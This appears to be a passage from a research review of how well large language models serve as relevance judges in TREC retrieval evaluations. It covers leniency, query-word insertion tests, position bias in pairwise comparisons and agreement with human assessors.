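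Part of the excess may come from the prompt, which adds worked examples to the TREC scale. In one example, the sentence "Labradors are friendly dogs often used as guide animals" gets a 2 for the query "Labrador breed", though a strict assessor might call it merely related. The prompt was the same with and without reasoning, so it can't by itself explain why reasoning raised the grades. Stronger models have appeared since both studies, and neither result shows how lenient those models are.

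### Whether the human labels are wrong

Benescu and de Jong instead attribute the higher grades to human assessors missing relevant passages whose wording differed from the query. They examined all 94 passages that people had graded 0 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning had graded 3, and judged that the human label was wrong for 89 of them and the model's for only five. One passage that people graded 0 for the query "definition declaratory judgment" defines the term as a court judgment that determines the parties' rights without ordering anything, so the human grade is hard to defend.

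Other examples are less convincing. For the query "example of monotonic function", a human gave a 0 to a passage about a share of something that grew "monotonically with each successive election", and Benescu and de Jong count this as a mistake too. For a query about the life cycle of a flea, the quoted text describes insects that lay their eggs on moist soil, but fleas lay theirs on a host animal. Benescu and de Jong made these decisions themselves and leave regrading by trained annotators to future work, so 89 is probably too high.

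Even if all 89 corrections are right, they account for only about 7% of the gap between the human and LLM grades. GPT-5.1 with reasoning graded the collection's 9,260 labelled passages 0.44 higher on average than humans did, an excess of about 4,070 grade points. Changing 89 labels from 0 to 3 would remove 267 of those points and raise the average human grade from 0.79 to 0.82, compared with GPT-5.1's 1.23.

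A better test of the human labels is to have other people grade the same passages without seeing the first grades. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) did this for the 2019 track in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*. Eight search researchers, two per query, regraded the passages that had received a 1 or higher and 800 that had received a 0. They changed 13% of the 0s, and 77% of those changes were to a 1, so only about 3% of the 800 passages moved to the relevant side of the scale (2 or higher). They also often lowered a 1 to a 0 or a 2 to a 1.

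At these rates, faulty 0s could account for only a small part of the leniency that Yu and colleagues measured. If 3% of the 0s in a typical pool are really relevant, they make up about 2% of the pool, while the four small models overrated 19–45% of passages on the yes-or-no scale. On the four-grade scale, the corrections would apply to about 8% of the pool, while the models overrated 45–67% of passages. The new assessors also tended to lower other grades, which would widen the gap between people and models.

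Parry and colleagues' work also suggests a reason for some of the disputed 0s. In nine cases, a new assessor gave a 3 to a passage that had originally received a 0. Some of these passages refer to the subject of the query only as "it" or "they", so a reader has to infer, for example, that a sentence about growth is about goldfish. Some assessors refused to count such passages because they don't make sense alone. Several of Benescu and de Jong's examples have the same problem, including one on how large goldfish grow. Two assessors can therefore give the same passage a 0 and a 3 because they follow different rules about missing context, even if neither misread it.

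The objection applies more broadly because TREC defines a 0 as a passage that has nothing to do with the query. Few passages in a pool of top search results literally fit that description, so a model that gives a 1 to everything on topic may be following the written scale more closely than people do. This could explain many of the 0s that GPT-5.1 raised to 1. But the new assessors used the same grade descriptions and kept 87% of the 0s, so people seem to share a broader reading of "irrelevant" than the wording implies. The literal reading also can't justify a 2, which requires at least some answer.

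People disagree with each other a lot about these passages. Parry and colleagues' new assessors had a kappa of 0.11 to 0.19 with the original labels on four grades, and 0.28 to 0.31 on yes or no. The small models' kappas for 2019 are similar or better, at 0.11 to 0.22 and 0.25 to 0.42. The comparison favors the models, because the regraded sample left out most of the easy 0s. The new assessors also tended to lower grades while the models tended to raise them, a difference that kappa doesn't measure.

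The strongest evidence against the objection comes from documents on which several experts agree. In Fernandes and colleagues' Brazilian collection, there were 360 pairs that every auditor who graded them called irrelevant. The six combinations of model and prompt agreed on only 48–77% of these and graded the rest higher. One careless assessor cannot explain that. However, the auditors started from each document's title and summary and could choose whether to open the full text, which the models always received. They could all have missed something deep in a long document, though this seems unlikely in a quarter of the cases.

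### Causes, rankings and published labels

The comparisons measure leniency but don't identify its cause. One possible cause is the lack of a description of what the searcher needs. The Deep Learning queries come without one, and two of Parry and colleagues' assessors read "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" very differently. One imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect, while the other rejected nearly every passage because they imagined a medical reader who already knew the conditions and wanted only the connection between them. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) reports that a model's agreement with human labels depends heavily on how the prompt describes the need. A model may therefore look lenient because it accepts passages that fit any reasonable interpretation of a query, while the assessor had one in mind.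 Words shared by the query and passage, passage length and other features could also raise grades, and separating these causes requires experiments that change one feature at a time.

Closer agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee a better ranking of search systems. Sabiazinho-4 overrated the legal documents much more than DeepSeek-V3.2 did, yet its labels often produced a ranking of 15 search systems closer to the one produced by the auditors' labels. A table of matching and mismatching labels doesn't show how the errors are distributed across systems.

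The Deep Learning labels have been public for years, so models may have trained on them. A judge that had learned the labels would agree with people more closely on those passages than on new ones, and would seem less lenient than it is. Parry and colleagues raise a related concern about search systems, which developers have tuned against the 2019 labels so often that the systems may now fit one set of assessors' opinions. Fernandes and colleagues provide a partial check with labels they introduced in 2026. The version of GPT-5 mini they tested dates from August 2025, so it is unlikely to have trained on these labels, but it still graded the documents almost half a grade too high on a three-grade scale.

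## Controlled tests of what raises a relevance label

Comparing labels on real passages can't show what raises them, because the passages' features vary together. Alaofi and colleagues found in 2024 that the passages GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it rightly rejected and 74% for those it rightly accepted. The shared words might have caused the errors, but a passage that repeats most of a query is usually also about the same subject, which could equally have been the cause.

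A controlled test can separate the two. The experimenter changes one feature of a passage and has the same judge grade it again with the same prompt. If the change can't make the passage more useful to the searcher, a consistent rise in the label points to the feature as the cause. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used this method on models that rank search results in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* They put made-up publication dates in front of passages and found a bias towards those with newer dates. Another advantage of edited passages is that a model can't have memorised their labels.

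### Query words in text that answers nothing

Alaofi and colleagues inserted queries into nonsense passages and real passages. Each nonsense passage consisted of 100 words drawn at random from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English, and there was one for each of the 53 queries in the 2021 Deep Learning track. Both the NIST assessors and the model under test had labelled the real passages not relevant, and there were 50 of these for each combination of model and prompt. The researchers inserted either the whole query at a random position or each of its words at a separate random position.

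Neither insertion adds an answer, so the correct label is still 0, and the score was the average distance from 0. A judge that gave a quarter of the passages a 3 and the rest a 0 would score 0.75. Unlike Cohen's kappa, the score weights a 3 three times as heavily as a 1.

GPT-4 with the basic prompt gave a label of 3 to about 26% of the nonsense passages that contained the whole query, or roughly 14 of 53. Scattered query words misled it less often than the intact query did, and the two longer prompts made it less susceptible. Across the nine models, errors were generally larger on the real passages than on the nonsense, although GPT-4's errors on the real passages with the basic prompt were milder, mostly labels of 1. GPT-4o was the least susceptible, especially on the nonsense, and most of the other models were susceptible to some degree.

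Alaofi and colleagues also put a different sentence in front of the same kinds of text, claiming that the passage was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. When the text was nonsense, every large model except Command-R+ still gave it a 0 each time. This plain claim of relevance did not raise GPT-4's labels, although the query's own words did, so it is unlikely that just any inserted sentence would have raised them.

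Judges that agreed better with people were usually harder to mislead. Across the 27 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between kappa and the error on these tests was -0.68. The basic prompt was an exception, with high kappa but also high error.

These results come from models of early 2024, and a repeat with slightly newer models found a much smaller effect. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) inserted queries and keywords into random passages and into scrambled words. GPT-4o gave a 2 or 3 to at most 1% of these texts in any set-up. Llama 3.1 8B did so for less than 6% in every set-up except one, in which it gave a 2 or 3 to 22% of scrambled texts with keywords at the end. Tamber and Lin did not count 1s, the grade that GPT-4 had most often given to real passages with added query words.

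### Three sentences about goldfish

Adding query words shows that words can raise a label, but not how their effect compares with that of an actual answer. Yu and colleagues tested both by placing a single sentence at the start of passages that people and the judge had both labelled non-relevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", the three versions were:

- An answer without the query words: a sentence stating that "orange cyprinids" keep increasing in size throughout their lives. (Cyprinids are the carp family, to which goldfish belong.)
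- The query words without an answer: a sentence presenting "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of how words are grouped in text.
- The bare query: "do goldfish grow."

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the answers, and Yu and colleagues checked each by hand. The second version used one fixed template for every query, so only the words changed.

The four small models, which had also overrated passages in the label comparisons, reacted very differently. Qwen still mostly gave a 0 when the query words appeared without an answer. Gemma raised its labels about as much for the query words alone as for a real answer. When the bare query was placed at the start, Gemma gave most passages a 3, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant. Yu and colleagues conclude that the full query can override a judge's sense of meaning "in most cases", which describes Gemma better than Mistral or Qwen.

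The bare query raised labels more than the template did, although both contain the same main words. Alaofi and colleagues had likewise found that the intact query raised labels more than its scattered words did. A judge that only counted matching words would treat the two alike, so the wording of the query as a whole seems to matter, possibly because a question at the top of a passage looks like a heading and leads a reader to expect an answer underneath. But that can't explain GPT-4's errors on nonsense passages, where the query sat at a random position among unrelated words.

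Real answers without query words mostly received a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3. These results only partly support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that there is a systematic failure to recognise relevance when the words don't match. One answering sentence in front of an irrelevant passage deserves a 2 on TREC's scale, so only the 0s and 1s are too low. Some of those may be defensible too, since a reader has to know that an orange cyprinid is a goldfish. Nobody collected human labels for the edited passages, and Parry and colleagues' assessors had disagreed about goldfish passages that required less inference than this one.

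Another weakness of the design is that every passage started with a 0 from the judge, so any change in its label had to be a rise. Even a neutral sentence might have raised a few labels, and Yu and colleagues did not test one for comparison. Small rises are therefore hard to interpret, but Gemma's 3s are too frequent and too extreme to be random disturbance.

### Rewriting for voice and length

Yu and colleagues then tested features unrelated to the query. For each query and model, they took up to 20 passages at each of the four labels the model had assigned, and had Gemini rewrite each passage in four ways: in the active voice, in the passive voice, as a summary and as an expanded version. The models then graded only the rewrites that Gemini itself judged to have the same meaning as the original.

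The active-voice and passive-voice versions had nearly the same effect on labels. Summaries lowered labels in all four models. Expansion raised the labels of passages that had started low but could lower those of passages that had started high. Yu and colleagues conclude that the judges are biased against short passages.

The summary result supports this better than the expansion result does. If rewording alone makes a judge's grades vary at random, low labels will rise and high ones will fall whatever happens to the length, because a 0 can only rise and a 3 can only fall. Expansion could also have changed the correct label. Extra text may supply part of an answer that the original lacked, or it may dilute a passage that was devoted to the query, which would justify lowering a 3 to a 2. Summarizing can change the correct label too, since a summary written without the query in view can drop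 the one detail the searcher wanted. Gemini's check was supposed to exclude such cases, but Gemini was checking its own work.

A larger experiment on summaries offers a check. Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, had GPT-4o summarise documents in at most 80 or 120 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B then graded the full texts and the summaries with UMBRELA's prompt. The collections were the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks and the 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Their figures for how often each judge used each grade give these averages:

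| Judge and collection | Full text | 120-token summary | 80-token summary | Human labels, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2019 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o, 2020 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, RAG 2024 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2019 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2020 | 1.01 | 0.81 | 1.38 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RAG 2024 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 1.69 | 1.03 |

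Summaries lowered the average label in every row except one, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding, but the size of the drop doesn't follow the amount of text removed. The Deep Learning passages were already short, and the token counts Mohtadi and colleagues report imply that summarising removed at most a few dozen tokens from each. The RAG documents averaged about 363 tokens, so an 80-token limit cut them by more than three quarters, yet GPT-4o's average fell by only 0.03. Llama graded the shorter summaries higher than the longer ones on two of the three collections, which is the opposite of what should happen if length itself raised labels.

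With the shorter RAG summaries, GPT-4o's share of 0s rose from 21% to 26%, closer to the human 37%, and its share of 3s rose from 3% to 5%. Mohtadi and colleagues suggest that summarising removes distracting context. That would explain why 0s and 3s both became more common while the average label hardly changed.

### Limits of the passages and the judges

Few real passages open with a sentence about word grouping, and none consist of random dictionary words around a query. Such artificial texts are useful because their correct label is obvious, but they can't be used to estimate how large an effect would be in a normal pool. Real web pages do repeat likely queries in headings and lists, as the business-architect passage did, though usually alongside related text. Some evidence from ordinary passages is consistent with the results from artificial ones. Alaofi and colleagues (2026) report that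 LLM labels may favour traditional search systems over neural ones, which would be expected if LLM judges give too much credit for the matching words that traditional systems rely on.

Saha and colleagues found little sign of the effect in whole Wikipedia articles. For non-relevant articles near the top of the search rankings, they compared Llama 3.1 8B's probability of relevance with BM25, a standard score for how well a document's words match a query. The rank correlation was only 0.26 and 0.28 on the two sets of queries, and they conclude that wrong acceptances are not strongly associated with query words. The comparison probably understates the connection, because articles near the top of a ranking already tend to match the query's words, which leaves less variation to correlate. BM25 also measures something different from a repeated query. Still, the model wrongly accepted about 70%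 of these articles, so it must have been responding to more than differences in word matching.

Yu and colleagues' judges were all small, and small models react more strongly to many kinds of change. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) kept the text fixed and changed the role the prompt gave the judge, such as a subject expert or a checker of evidence. Labels usually stayed close to those from the standard UMBRELA prompt, with some shifts in strictness. The larger models still ranked search systems much as before, but the smaller ones were less stable. Gemma's response to a bare query is therefore weak evidence about how a large judge would respond, and none of the keyword or rewriting tests included a frontier model from 2026. Yu and colleagues also used only variants of a single prompt, and the choice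 of prompt made a large difference to GPT-4 in the earlier tests.

### Which causes the tests support

Word overlap has the best causal evidence. Adding query words to text that didn't answer the query raised labels in most of the 2024 models and in some of Yu and colleagues' small ones, and inserting the intact query had the strongest effect. But word overlap can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen overrated nearly half of ordinary passages even though added query words mostly didn't raise its labels. Those passages share both words and a subject with the query, and none of these tests separates the two by changing the subject while keeping the words fixed.

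The evidence that length raises labels is much weaker. Summaries usually lowered labels, but cutting long documents by three quarters barely changed GPT-4o's average label. Alaofi and colleagues also tested nonsense passages of 200 and 400 words with the query inserted only once. They found no consistent effect of length except in GPT-4, which made more errors on longer passages. Length may affect particular judges, but these results don't show that it generally causes leniency.

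Yu and colleagues describe their judges as having a "systematic reluctance" to label passages non-relevant. Some older models did show this. For at least one prompt each, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B rejected so few passages that Alaofi and colleagues couldn't find 50 that the assessors had also rejected, even though the assessors had given a 0 to about 1,450 passages in the sample. But "reluctance" mostly restates the leniency it is supposed to explain, and not every judge shows it. GPT-4o readily gave a 0 to nonsense, and Upadhyay and colleagues found that UMBRELA gave a 0 to many passages from 2019 that people had graded 3.

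The grades in Mohtadi and colleagues' experiment with summaries suggest that LLM judges underuse different parts of the scale. On full texts, GPT-4o gave 28–57% of documents a 1, compared with 17–31% for people, but it gave 2s and 3s about as often as people did or less often. It seems to have applied TREC's definition of a 0 literally. Llama 3.1 8B gave only 4–7% of documents a 1 and gave 41–72% a 2 or 3, compared with 15–32% for people. Llama had trouble with the boundary between 1 and 2, which is the more important one. Giving more 0s would bring GPT-4o's grades closer to the human grades, but it would help Llama only if the extra 0s replaced undeserved 2s and 3s.

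The remaining candidate is unwarranted inference, where a judge knows the answer to a query, or guesses it from context, and credits the passage with containing it. None of these experiments isolates this. Alaofi and colleagues came close with an explanation prompt that invited the model to use its "internal knowledge" and common sense. If that knowledge raised the grades, this prompt should have produced more "relevant" labels than the basic prompt, but four of the five stronger models gave fewer. Only GPT-4o gave more, 38% against 32%. However, having to explain a grade may have made the models more careful and hidden such an increase. A cleaner test would delete only the answer from a passage that contains one, and compare queries whose answers the judge knows with queries whose answers it doesn't.

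## Controlled tests of telling close results apart

Editing a passage can show what raises its label, but it can't show whether a judge can tell a good set of results from a slightly worse one. That test requires results whose true order is known in advance. Researchers have obtained them either by damaging an ideal ranking or by pairing passages that people had graded differently.

### Rankings damaged on purpose

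Balog and colleagues built "oracle" rankings from human labels. For each query in the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks, they took the top 100 passages by BM25 score, dropped those that TREC's assessors hadn't labelled, and sorted the rest by human label to get the best possible order for those passages. They then made five worse versions by swapping results near the top with results at the bottom. The mildest version swaps the third result with the third from last, and the most damaged makes two such swaps, at the first and second ranks.

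Under the human labels, all 15 pairs among the six rankings differed significantly. Gemini models then graded the passages with UMBRELA's prompt. The smallest model's labels were almost unrelated to the human ones, so Balog and colleagues set it aside. The nDCG@10 scores from the human labels and from Gemini 1.5 Pro were:

| Ranking | Human, 2019 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2019 | Human, 2020 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2020 |
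|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by human label | 0.892 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.824 |
| 3rd result swapped | 0.824 | 0.827 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| 2nd result swapped | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.790 | 0.797 |
| 1st result swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | 0.764 | 0.776 |
| 2nd and 3rd swapped | 0.739 | 0.771 | 0.706 | 0.765 |
| 1st and 2nd swapped | 0.713 | 0.783 | 0.672 | 0.746 |
| Best minus worst | 0.179 | 0.093 | 0.199 | 0.078 |

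Kendall's tau between the human and Gemini orderings was 0.60 in 2019 and 0.867 in 2020. With only six rankings, each reversed pair lowers tau by 0.133, so the judge reversed three of the 15 pairs in 2019 and one in 2020. The two other Gemini judges, 1 Pro and 1.5 Flash, reversed exactly the same pairs. The pair reversed in 2020 differed by only 0.005 under the human labels. Small gaps don't fully explain the 2019 errors, because the judges correctly ordered the closest pair (0.010 apart) and reversed pairs with gaps of 0.011, 0.021 and 0.026. The shared reversals suggest a systematic difference from the human labels, although the three models' results are hardly independent because the models come from one family and used the same prompt.

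The models' scores were also closer together than people's. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gap between the best and worst rankings was 52% of the human gap on the 2019 data and 39% on the 2020 data. With the older Gemini 1 Pro, it was 37% and 31%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the most damaged rankings higher than people did and the ideal ranking lower.

Leniency is only part of the reason the scores bunch together. The ideal ranking was sorted using one set of labels, so any other set, strict or lenient, would probably lower its score. Labels from a second group of people would also have narrowed the gaps. Scoring the same rankings with the labels that Parry and colleagues collected for the 2019 passages would show how much of the bunching comes from ordinary disagreement between people.

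### Which differences count as significant

Among real systems, Gemini 1.5 Pro made errors in both directions. On the 2019 data, human judges' scores put RankT5, a fine-tuned ranking model, ahead of a simpler method that asks FLAN-T5-XXL whether each passage answers the query (0.731 against 0.673, p < 0.001). Gemini's scores also put RankT5 ahead, but by only 0.035, which was not significant.

The opposite happened with two rankers that compare passages in pairs, one using FLAN-UL2 and the other Gemini 1.5 Flash. With human labels, their scores did not differ significantly in either year. With Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, the Gemini-based ranker scored significantly higher in both years, even though its 2020 score from the human labels was slightly lower (0.699 against 0.718).

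Significance depends on the size of a gap relative to how much it varies from query to query, and score compression can shrink both. A lenient judge can therefore produce significant differences that human labels don't, as well as miss ones that they do. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found both errors among runs submitted to the Deep Learning tracks. With equal numbers of queries and nDCG as the measure, 6–17% of the differences that were significant under human labels were not significant under GPT-4's, and 36–67% of those that were not significant under human labels became significant. These rates probably overstate GPT-4's errors, because the people and GPT-4 had labelled different queries, and the significant differences would also vary between two sets of queries labelled by people.

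Newer judges have done better on pairs of systems that human labels clearly separate. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 rerankers, which are models that reorder the results of a first search. An LLM judge scored passages in groups of ten and checked each passage against five yes-or-no criteria, and a statistical model combined the scores with the results of those checks. NIST's 2019 labels significantly separated 14 of the 91 pairs of rerankers, and its 2020 labels separated 37. The combined score favoured the same reranker as NIST's labels in all 51 cases, with either of two open models as the judge.

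Schmidt and colleagues worked at Cohere, which sells two of the rerankers, but NIST's assessors had no commercial interest in the results. In a separate study with paid annotators, when the same method scored two rerankers' top-five lists less than 0.02 apart, the annotators agreed with its choice only 47% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

### LLM-based rankers above the ideal order

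Balog and colleagues also scored seven LLM-based rankers that had reordered the same BM25 results. On the 2019 data, the rankers scored 0.673 to 0.747 under the human labels, far below the ideal ranking's 0.892. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, they scored 0.881 to 0.947, above the ideal ranking's 0.864. Across the three LLM judges and both years, the rankers beat the ideal ranking in 39 of 42 comparisons, and the other three were ties or near-ties.

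Uniform leniency can't produce this result. If a judge raised half of all 1s to 2s at random, sorting by human label would still put the passages with the highest expected grades first, so no other order of the same passages could beat it except by luck. An LLM-based ranker can beat it consistently only if the judge's errors favour the passages that the ranker puts near the top.

The favouritism probably arises because ranking and judging are nearly the same task. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, tested an extreme case by reordering the TREC 2024 runs with UMBRELA's own labels. Twelve of the reordered runs scored above 0.95 on UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 on human labels. Machine-written text doesn't seem to be the cause, since the passages predate modern AI writing tools, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades did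 not rise when Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite them.

Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested this overlap in reverse by turning eight rerankers into judges. Each tended to give its own ranking the highest score, followed by those of other models in its family. The first result is nearly guaranteed, because a reranker that labels every passage above a cutoff as relevant also ranks those passages first. The preference for related models is more informative, because those models score passages differently. For example, the judges built on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of RankLLaMA each put their own ranking first and the other's second.

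But Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the scores of BM25, which uses no LLM, about as much as those of the LLM-based rankers, so Balog and colleagues' results don't show that it favoured LLM-based rankers over conventional search. BM25 rose from 0.506 under the human labels to 0.712 under Gemini in 2019, and from 0.483 to 0.719 in 2020, while the LLM-based rankers rose by 0.19 to 0.24. Balog and colleagues conclude that LLM judges severely underestimate systems that don't use LLMs. That is true of the oracle rankings, which nobody could build without the human labels, but not of BM25, the only real system without an LLM in the experiment. BM25 did have more room to rise, so Gemini could still have favoured the LLM-based rankers somewhat.

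The rankers and the judge might also agree because both detect differences that the human labels miss. With only four grades, many passages are tied, and the ideal ranking can't put the better of two tied passages first. Schmidt and colleagues tested rerankers that the company ZeroEntropy had trained on LLM preferences. Their LLM-based score ranked one of these first in both Deep Learning years, while NIST's labels put it 14th of 18 systems in 2019 and 9th in 2020. On other collections, they took 66 comparisons in which their score ranked a ZeroEntropy reranker above its rival and the existing human labels did the reverse. New annotators, who didn't know which system had found which document, preferred the ZeroEntropy reranker in 79% of them. The annotators' questions resembled the judge's criteria, which may have raised that figure. Still, a judge isn't always wrong when it ranks an LLM-trained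 system higher than the old labels do.

### Best, acceptable and unacceptable passages

Yu and colleagues tested models on pairs of passages rather than whole rankings, using a design from Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*. For each query, the "best" passages are those with the highest human grade given to any passage, "unacceptable" passages are non-relevant, and "acceptable" ones fall in between. Yu and colleagues sampled 20 pairs per query from each of the three possible combinations of these categories and asked their four small models which passage was more relevant. The models had to pick one, but if a model's choice flipped when the order of the passages was reversed, Yu and colleagues counted it as a tie.

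| Model and year | Better passage wins | Tie | Worse passage wins | Better passage wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, 2019 | 50.4% | 43.7% | 5.9% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 2019 | 57.6% | 32.0% | 10.4% | 84.7% |
| Mistral 7B, 2019 | 56.5% | 35.6% | 7.9% | 87.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B, 2019 | 50.6% | 45.4% | 4.0% | 92.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 2020 | 53.8% | 39.9% | 6.3% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 2020 | 60.0% | 23.8% (probably 29.8%) | 10.2% | 85.5% |
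| Mistral 7B, 2020 | 61.4% | 30.4% | 8.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B, 2020 | 54.4% | 41.5% | 4.0% | 93.1% |

The published tie rates run from 24% to 45%. The lowest figure is probably a misprint, because the other figures in that row leave 29.8% for ties, so the true range is more likely 30–45%. The accuracy of 85–93% excludes ties, so it leaves out the pairs that the models found hardest. Even when one passage was among the best and the other was unacceptable, nearly a third of the comparisons ended in a tie.

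Larger models and different prompts change these numbers a great deal, so a tie doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't tell two passages apart. In Arabzadeh and Clarke's original test, GPT-4o compared a sample of each query's passages in pairs, and a passage's score was the number of comparisons it won. The better passage had the higher score in 91% of best-against-unacceptable pairs and 71% of best-against-acceptable pairs. These figures aren't directly comparable with Yu and colleagues' results, because each score draws on several comparisons. Arabzadeh and Clarke's companion study, *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025), compared prompts from different sources and counted a pair as right only if the model chose the better passage in both orders. GPT-4o got 85% of pairs right on average with prompts written by LLMs, but only 58%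 with prompts written by human experts, which varied widely in their results. Llama 3.2 3B got 44% and 33%.

### What a tie means

Yu and colleagues interpret a tie as the model treating both passages as equally relevant, and so overrating the worse one. Others call the same behaviour position bias. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed to reverse its verdict 25% of the time when two answers swapped places, Qwen 3 4B 44% of the time and Llama 3 8B 76% of the time. A judge choosing at random between two answers would contradict itself half the time, or two-thirds of the time if it could also declare a tie. Llama's rate is higher than both, so position must have influenced its choices.

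Suppose a judge perceives an advantage *d* for the better passage and has a pull *b* towards whichever passage comes first, with *b* negative if it leans towards the second. It picks the better passage when *d* + *b* > 0 if that passage comes first, and when *d* − *b* > 0 if it comes second. The two verdicts contradict each other when

$$|d|<|b|$$

A tie therefore means that any difference the judge detected was smaller than the effect of its position bias, not that it detected none. A judge with a strong position bias will produce many ties even if it detects most of the differences, while a judge with a weak bias will produce few.

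Yu and colleagues' figures allow a partial test of whether position or random error caused the ties. If position had no systematic effect and each verdict contained some random error, a judge that was right a share *m* of the time, counting each order separately, would contradict itself and produce a tie on at most 2*m*(1 − *m*) of the pairs. Qwen was right 73% of the time in 2019, which allows at most 39% ties, but it had 45%. It also exceeded the limit in 2020, and Gemma did so by smaller margins in both years. Position must therefore explain some of Qwen's ties and probably some of Gemma's, while Llama's and Mistral's rates fit either explanation. For most tied pairs, the models also had high confidence in both contradictory verdicts, which is hard to reconcile with random error.

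Splitting the ties by direction would be more informative. *BayesJudge* (2026) does this for article summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts, of which 794 favoured whichever summary came second both times and only one favoured whichever came first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave only 142 such verdicts, with 68 for the second position and 38 for the first. A split as one-sided as Haiku's rules out random choice, but a judge that sees two equal texts and always defaults to the second would also produce it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) therefore included pairs of identical answers, for which any consistent choice must come from position.

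Even when a tie reflects a real failure to see a difference, it isn't evidence of leniency by itself, because the judge may have overrated the worse passage, underrated the better one, or both. If leniency were the main cause, the most lenient models should also have the most ties, but Qwen had the lowest mean bias of the four models on graded labels and the highest tie rate in both years. Four models are too few to settle the question. Grading both passages of each tied pair separately would settle it, since the worse passage's grade would usually be too high if leniency were the cause.

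Some ties may also be correct. Zhao and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of answers in which one was only slightly more specific, and at least one of two human annotators called 96 of them ties. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of another 100 pairs, where the other answer left out a necessary step. Yu and colleagues assume that every difference in grade is a real difference in quality. This is reasonable when comparing a best passage with an unacceptable one, but less certain for neighbouring grades, on which human assessors often disagree.

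### Missing a difference and preferring the worse passage

If each tie counts as half a win for both passages, the better passage's lead is its share of wins minus the worse one's. A perfect judge would give it a lead of 100 points, but Yu and colleagues' models gave it 44 to 53. Each percentage point of pairs that end in a tie reduces the lead by one point, and each percentage point won by the worse passage reduces it by two. Ties were so much more common that they still account for about 60% of the loss for Llama and 85% for Qwen. In 2019, both models gave the better passage nearly the same lead, about 47 points, although Llama chose the worse passage more than twice as often.

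This makes the choice between the two errors look less important than it is. Ties narrow the gap between two systems but favour neither, as long as the judge is given the passages in both orders. If it is given only one order, the same position bias favours whichever system's passage is always in the preferred position. Wins for the worse passage can reverse the result if they mostly benefit one system. Both problems occurred in the oracle experiment, where bunched scores made true differences look smaller and errors favoured the LLM-based rankers.

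A prompt that corrects one error can also cause the other. Zhao and colleagues found that recent models often preferred answers decorated with source labels, even when the content was the same. Instructions to ignore such decoration removed the preference but also produced ties on pairs with a real difference. Under a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer in all 100 pairs where the other answer was missing a step. Under the strictest prompt, they chose it only 2% and 11% of the time and called nearly all the other pairs ties, which shows that the instructions caused the ties, since both models could detect the difference without them.

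## Evidence from TREC evaluation campaigns

The largest test of whether an LLM judge can replace people took place in TREC's 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches for passages and then writes an answer from them. The track's retrieval task covered only the search, and each run ranked 100 passages for each of 301 queries. Nineteen teams submitted 77 runs, and the organisers compared four ways of labelling the passages:

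- People graded them by TREC's usual procedure.
- UMBRELA graded them without human help.
- UMBRELA filtered them, and people graded those that remained.
- UMBRELA graded them, and people revised its grades.

### UMBRELA against people in 2024

Kendall's tau between the rankings of runs from UMBRELA's fully automatic labels and from fully manual labels was 0.890, with nDCG@20 as the measure. The two rankings disagreed on about 5.5% of pairs of runs (160 of 2,926), somewhat more than the 3% that TREC reports for two sets of human labels. Agreement was much weaker on single queries, where tau was only 0.553 and about 22% of pairs were in opposite orders.

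The assessors' stricter standard made a large difference at the top of the scale. UMBRELA and the assessors both gave 263 passages a 3, but UMBRELA also gave a 3 to another 384 that the assessors graded 2. These errors don't change the yes-or-no label, but they hide differences between good and excellent passages. In Mohtadi and colleagues' later experiment on this track's documents, GPT-4o also gave fewer 0s than people did, but its average grade was almost the same as theirs.

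The organisers thought UMBRELA's grade was better in some of the disagreements they examined. Several of them had built UMBRELA, so they had an interest in the answer. But Parry and colleagues' regrading of the 2019 passages also shows that people can reasonably reject an earlier assessor's grade.

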